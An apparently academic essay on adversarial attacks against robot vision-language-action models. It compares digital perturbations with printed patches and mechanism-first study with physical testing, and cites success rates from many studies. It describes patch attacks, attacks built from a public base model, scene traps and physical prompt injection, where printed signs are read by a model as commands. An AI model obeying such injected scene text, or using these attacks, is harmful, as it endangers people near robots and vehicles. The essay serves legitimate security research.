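Convenience may explain equally well why researchers study digital attacks first. The survey by Li and colleagues lists the LIBERO simulator as the test platform for ADVLA, EDPA and several other white-box attacks. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can run such tests on public models, without owning a robot, and compare the scores with those in earlier papers. The number of digital studies is therefore no evidence that researchers accept the argument, or that it is right.

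### Changing one factor at a time

Digital experiments can isolate causes inside a model precisely. Pan and colleagues strengthened one term in an attack's objective while keeping the model, tasks and search length the same. Trinh and colleagues disturbed one stage of the model per run to find out where errors grow. When they added noise directly to the movement commands, all three models behaved alike, with success rates of at least 76% under weak noise and at most 9% under strong noise. The large differences they found under image noise must therefore arise before the final command. An experiment with a printed patch couldn't have shown this, because a patch disturbs every stage at once.

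However, researchers can isolate physical factors too. Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed scenes let them move a virtual camera without changing the patch. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) used a simpler method, "paper dolls", printed photographs that researchers dress with separately printed patches. The patches worked less well on the dolls than in software, although the printouts were faithful copies. The paper attributes most of the loss to imaging effects such as pixelation, compression and the camera's processing. It reached that conclusion without examining the model's internal values.

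Changing one factor at a time can also hide effects that need two factors together. Suppose a patch works only in bright light and near the centre of the image, and the experiment starts with a dim scene and an off-centre patch. Brightening the scene or moving the patch would have no effect on its own, so an experimenter who tried only those two changes would conclude that neither factor matters. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) varied the brightness of a scene digitally and found that the results depended heavily on where the patch was. It concludes that real conditions are hard to reproduce accurately in software. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers often study models alone, although in practice the models are parts of larger systems.

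The isolation premise holds for causes inside the model, since no physical setup can restore a single internal value without changing the others. But researchers can vary printing, light and viewpoint one at a time or in combination without a theory of the model, so the premise is wrong about those factors.

### The shared path through the encoder

In a model like OpenVLA, a faint digital change and a printed patch must both alter the encoder's output to affect the robot. But they may move the encoded image in different directions, and if they do, studying the digital change reveals little about the patch.

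The size of the internal change doesn't reliably predict failure either. *PASA-KV* (2026), a study of attacks on world action models, found that a stronger or broader internal disturbance did not necessarily make the robot fail more. *PASA-KV* therefore measured how much a disturbance changes the visual information that reaches the movement-generating part of the model. Even under an attack designed around that route, which was built to exploit a weakness in FastWAM, two other models, LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy, still succeeded in 87.2% and 89.2% of attempts.

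Researchers could test the shared-pathway premise directly by comparing the internal shift from a digital patch with the shift from a photograph of its print. They would hold the robot still and photograph the scene three times: without a patch, with the printed patch, and with a random print of the same size in the same place. They would then paste the digital versions of both patterns into the first photograph and compute:

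digital shift = encoding with digital patch − encoding with digital random pattern

print shift = encoding with printed patch − encoding with printed random pattern

Subtracting the random pattern removes much of the effect of having a sheet of paper in view. Suppose the latent space had only two dimensions and the digital shift were (3, 4), which has a size of 5. A print shift of (1.5, 2) would have the same direction and half the size, so the camera would have weakened the attack without changing its character. A print shift of (4, −3) would also have a size of 5 but be at right angles to the digital one, so the print would have an effect that was not tested in the digital experiment.

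Running the robot with the print in view would help to locate the cause of success or failure:

| Print shift | Robot's task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | Succeeds | Printing or the camera removed the pattern |
| Same direction as the digital shift, but smaller | Succeeds | Printing or the camera weakened the pattern |
| Similar to the digital shift | Succeeds | The robot tolerated or corrected the errors |
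| Similar to the digital shift | Fails | The digital explanation probably applies |
| Large, in another direction | Fails | The print works in some other way |

Researchers could measure how much of a shift in the model's internal representation comes from camera noise by repeatedly photographing an unchanged scene. They should also compare the movement commands that each image produces, because Dai and colleagues found that a few small components of an internal shift can cause most of the change in movement.

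This would be more informative than comparing pixels. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that printing changed 99.34% of a patch's pixels on average, but brightening every pixel by one unit would change 100% of them and probably make no difference to a detector. Detector confidence is a better measure of the damage from printing. Average confidence fell from 0.97 to 0.66 with digital patches but only to 0.90 with printed ones, so the printed patches kept a little under a quarter of the effect. The paper proposes optimising patches in the physical world from the start, which is the opposite of studying the mechanism first.

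Researchers who know the pathway can also make predictions to check in physical tests. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) describes an attacker who has only the public vision-language model that developers used to build a robot's model. The attack works best when the robot's model has kept the original way of encoding images and computes movements directly from it. It is weaker when further training has changed the encoding substantially, or when the model refines its movements over several steps. This evidence comes from simulation and still photographs, but a laboratory with several robots could use it to decide which to test physically first.

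However, the rule predicts vulnerability to that attack, not safety in general. It would classify models like π0.5 as fairly resistant because they refine their movements, but Tae and Lee made π0.5 fail almost every task with a patch aimed at the first refinement step.

### Cost and safety

A digital search can try thousands of changes in the time it takes to print and mount one. Pan and colleagues ran a new search every time the robot planned its next movements, which nobody could do with printed changes. A simulated arm also can't hit anyone when it moves incorrectly.

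This is a good reason to search digitally, but a weaker reason not to test physically. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (2026) reports 620 physical experiments on two surgical subtasks, conducted in a laboratory on phantoms, which are artificial stand-ins for a patient's body. The attacks lowered success rates by 61 percentage points on average. Using a real robot doesn't alone make an attack physical in the strict sense, but it does involve most of the cost and danger of physical testing. If each trial took two minutes, 620 trials would take about 21 hours of robot time, which is a lot for one graduate student but not for a company that sells robots.

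Surgery is among the most dangerous uses of a robot, so if researchers can test attacks on surgical robots without endangering a patient, they can probably also safely test attacks on a robot arm that moves bowls. Cars at normal speed and drones above people are harder to test safely, and scale models and closed test sites are only partial substitutes.

### What a failed print means

When a robot ignores a printed patch that was optimised only digitally, this is weak evidence that the model is robust, because the print may be poor. *TRAP* (2026), which describes a printable patch against models that write out their reasoning, reports that digitally optimised patches generally stop working once printed, because of the printer, the camera and the light.

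How weak depends on how often a print would work on a vulnerable model. Suppose a laboratory initially gives a 50% chance that its model is vulnerable. A print misleads 40% of vulnerable models and no robust ones. After one failed print, the chance that the model is vulnerable is:

( 0.5 × 0.6 ) / ( 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 ) = 37.5%

The test has barely changed the laboratory's opinion. Suppose instead that the researchers first confirm that the print affects the encoder in nearly the same way as the digital patch, and suppose that prints which pass this check mislead 90% of vulnerable models. The same failed trial would then be much stronger evidence, lowering the chance of vulnerability to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9%.

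Some checks on a print require no knowledge of the model's internals. TRAP photographs a printed board of reference colours and trains a small network to predict how the camera will record each one. Such a board can reveal colours that reproduce badly, but not whether the part of the pattern that matters to the model has survived. Shrestha and colleagues measured their printer's colours carefully, but they still consider the relationship between their simulated and physical results an open question, which their 21 failed physical tests couldn't settle.

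Failed digital attacks are also ambiguous, because the search may have missed a damaging change. Knowing the mechanism helps with both problems by showing whether the attacker's intended internal change occurred. The interpretation premise is therefore the best reason to study mechanisms early, but it applies mainly when an attack fails. If a robot drops the cup with an optimised print in view but not with a random one, the optimised print is dangerous even if no one can explain why.

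### Digital results as a worst case

The bounding premise doesn't hold in general. The faint changes used in most digital tests don't cover everything a printed attack can do, so a model that resists them can still be vulnerable to a patch.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares optimised textures on vehicles with a faint change to the whole image, computed using PGD and the model's internal features. The textures succeeded in 54% of cases on average and the faint change in 7%. The paper explains that the models pay most attention to roads, traffic and vehicles, so changes to many of the other pixels have little effect. The 7% might also reflect a small budget or a weak search. Either way, it was not an upper limit on how often the textures could succeed.

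Some physical dangers don't involve misleading the encoder. *EnvTrap* (2026) studies changes to a scene that make a robot's usual action hazardous. An attack that searches for the largest change in movement can't find this problem, because the robot moves as it normally would. The study has 143 scene templates, in matched versions with and without the trap, and found similar weaknesses on physical systems. Producing the failures required no access to the model or its instructions.

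The premise does hold in a narrower form. If the digital test covers every change that a certain kind of print could make to the image, its worst case is at least as bad as anything those prints could cause. The guarantee in *CertVLA* meets this condition, but a PGD result at 8/255 does not.

### Two laboratories

Two laboratories with the same robot arm, model and budget could each spend six months studying attacks. One might use digital attacks and learn which internal change makes the arm miss a cup, while the other puts printed patterns in front of the camera.

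Suppose each laboratory now tests a printed pattern and the robot picks up the cup as usual. The first laboratory can check whether the internal change occurred. If it didn't, the researchers can look for the fault in the colours, the resolution or the viewpoint. If it did, they can study how the robot recovered. The second laboratory learns only that this print did no harm under these conditions. After 30 such prints, it can draw useful conclusions about prints of that kind, but it still can't tell whether the model is robust or the patterns were bad.

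When the robot misses the cup, the two laboratories learn different things. The second laboratory has compared the pattern with a random print, so it can warn the robot's users that same day, but it doesn't know whether a new lens or a retrained encoder would remove the danger. The first laboratory had known for months that the model could fail, but it had to try a print to find out whether anything in front of the camera could cause the failure.

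The worst outcome for the first laboratory is to discover that no print produces the internal change it has been studying, which would leave it with a precise explanation of a problem that doesn't arise through a camera. Photographing one print in the first week could have given it an early sign of this. The second laboratory could likewise have avoided many of its wasted prints by comparing the encoder's representations of a single photographed print and the digital original.

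The two laboratories would also overlook different dangers. If the first prints only patterns that work in simulation, it will miss any that make only the real robot fail. In the study by Sohail and colleagues, a third of the patterns that made the real robot fail did not cause failure in simulation. The second laboratory could find one of these by chance, but without gradients it is unlikely to find a complicated pattern by trial and error.

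### Attackers who don't need gradients

Critics of research on digital attacks object that real attackers have easier methods. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that work on digital image attacks is "probably looking at a non-existent problem", because an attacker with that much access could often change the model's output directly. The objection applies to many of the attackers that papers assume, but not to every system, since someone who can overwrite a robot's goal image may have no control over its motors.

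Gilmer and colleagues examined papers on defences and found well over fifty that seemed to assume an attacker who receives an ordinary image and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the change to be undetectable, and found no compelling example. The most common motivation was an altered stop sign. They pointed out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

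Gilmer and colleagues also showed that protection against one kind of change to an image may help little against another. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits built by Mądry and colleagues. Nobody had broken it within the limit it was designed for, a maximum change to each pixel, although changes that were small by other measures could mislead it. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits readable and changed only the background, by as much as they liked, which reduced accuracy to 0%. Even drawing random lines across the image, with no information about the model, caused an error after a median of six tries.

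Goodfellow and colleagues originally intended small changes as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best solutions did not seem to do so. That should worry anyone who expects digital work on robots to carry over to harder problems.

However, they are criticizing research that claims to improve security, and they accept that researchers may have other reasons to study small changes. The criticism doesn't apply to work that explains how a robot's model fails without claiming to protect anyone, though such work then can't be justified by the danger to the public. Simple attacks like knocking over a sign also can't replace every other attack. Covering a robot's camera may stop it from working, but won't make it pick up a watch instead of a toy bee.

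In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, which had been unsure about some 9,000 web pages in one month. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

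They argue that attackers choose the method that works with the least money and effort, and that researchers measure both badly. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team used 608 queries and submitted first. Both teams relied on expertise, which a query count doesn't measure. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars.

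This evidence is suggestive but limited. An incident database can't include attacks that nobody recognised, and phishing pages are very different from robots. Apruzzese and colleagues admit in their slides that they can't yet prove their claim. The difficulty of an attack also changes. An attack that needs only a public vision-language model is much easier to carry out than one that requires the private weights of a robot's model.

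Attacks with written text provide more direct evidence. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed text where a model would see it and treat it as an instruction. The attacker has no access to the model's internals, can't query the target system and doesn't know what its user has asked. The attack succeeded in 70% to 98% of simulated cases across different models and tasks, and in more than 80% of tests with a camera on a real ground vehicle, under varied distance, light and blur.

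*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) also uses signs, but its attacker knows the task and can query the system. The attacker has no access to gradients or weights. In two real-vehicle settings, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in 88% and 92.5% of cases, while the same outcome occurred in 4% of cases without an attack. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rates were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without an attack.

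These attacks show that researchers can find serious physical weaknesses without studying a model's internal representation. Both exploit an easily described behaviour, in which the model reads text in the scene and follows it. They target general vision-language models that answer questions or choose plans, so their success rates may not apply to a VLA that outputs gripper movements directly.

Stopping a physical attack may still require understanding its mechanism. Burbano and colleagues point out that a defence can't simply remove all text from the image, because a vehicle has to read stop signs. The model must distinguish signs it should follow from signs it shouldn't. Researchers could look inside the model for the point where it begins to treat text as a command, but they would be starting from a physical attack they already know works.

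### Three conclusions of different strength

The premises can support three different conclusions, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that the mechanism is a sensible place to start, and it is well supported. Digital experiments can isolate internal causes, search many changes quickly and make a failed print easier to interpret. The LeWorldModel study, for example, traced a planning failure to a false position of a block without using a camera. None of this depends on the bounding premise. But the attacks with written text show that a physical observation can be an equally good starting point.

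The stronger claim that nobody can understand physical results without knowing the mechanism is false as a general rule. Tests with paper dolls suggested that the camera was the main reason printed patches lost strength. EOT made printed objects fool a classifier from many angles without any theory of what the classifier represented internally. *EnvTrap* attributed the robots' failures to insensitivity to the consequences of their actions, and trained a safety module to recognise hazardous scenes. On physical systems, the module reduced the rate at which robots triggered the traps by 62.9 percentage points.

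Behavioural tests alone can't identify which internal change carries an error from the image to the movement. Not every kind of understanding requires that knowledge, but someone who wants to repair an encoder may need it. SARF is a promising example, although its success doesn't prove that its designers' explanation was right.

The third conclusion, that physical tests can wait, doesn't follow from either of the others. Starting with one kind of experiment isn't a reason to postpone the other. Kurakin and colleagues found that the most damaging digital attack did the least damage once printed, so a laboratory that delays printing may spend its time explaining the wrong attack. In a survey of embodied-AI security, Liu and colleagues still list physical realisability among the field's open problems. They also warn that the number of papers on a type of attack measures researchers' attention,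 not the likelihood of an attack.

Researchers can also study the mechanism and run physical tests in the same project. *PASA-KV* studied an internal route and included tests on a real robot. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) tested printed patterns on V-JEPA 2, a model that learns to predict what happens in videos and can serve as the basis of a world model. The printed attack succeeded in 32.1% of cases when the model had to anticipate an action and 28.2% when it had to recognise one, a few points more than patterns made with EOT. The test needed a printer and a camera but no robot, so it was a cheap step between a digital attack and a full trial.

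Postponing physical tests until the mechanism is understood is reasonable when a test could injure someone, or when researchers want to explain a model and make no claims about its safety in use. The delay is hard to defend for a robot that already works near people. Its maker can test it now with printed patterns, random controls and written signs, then look for the cause of any failure.
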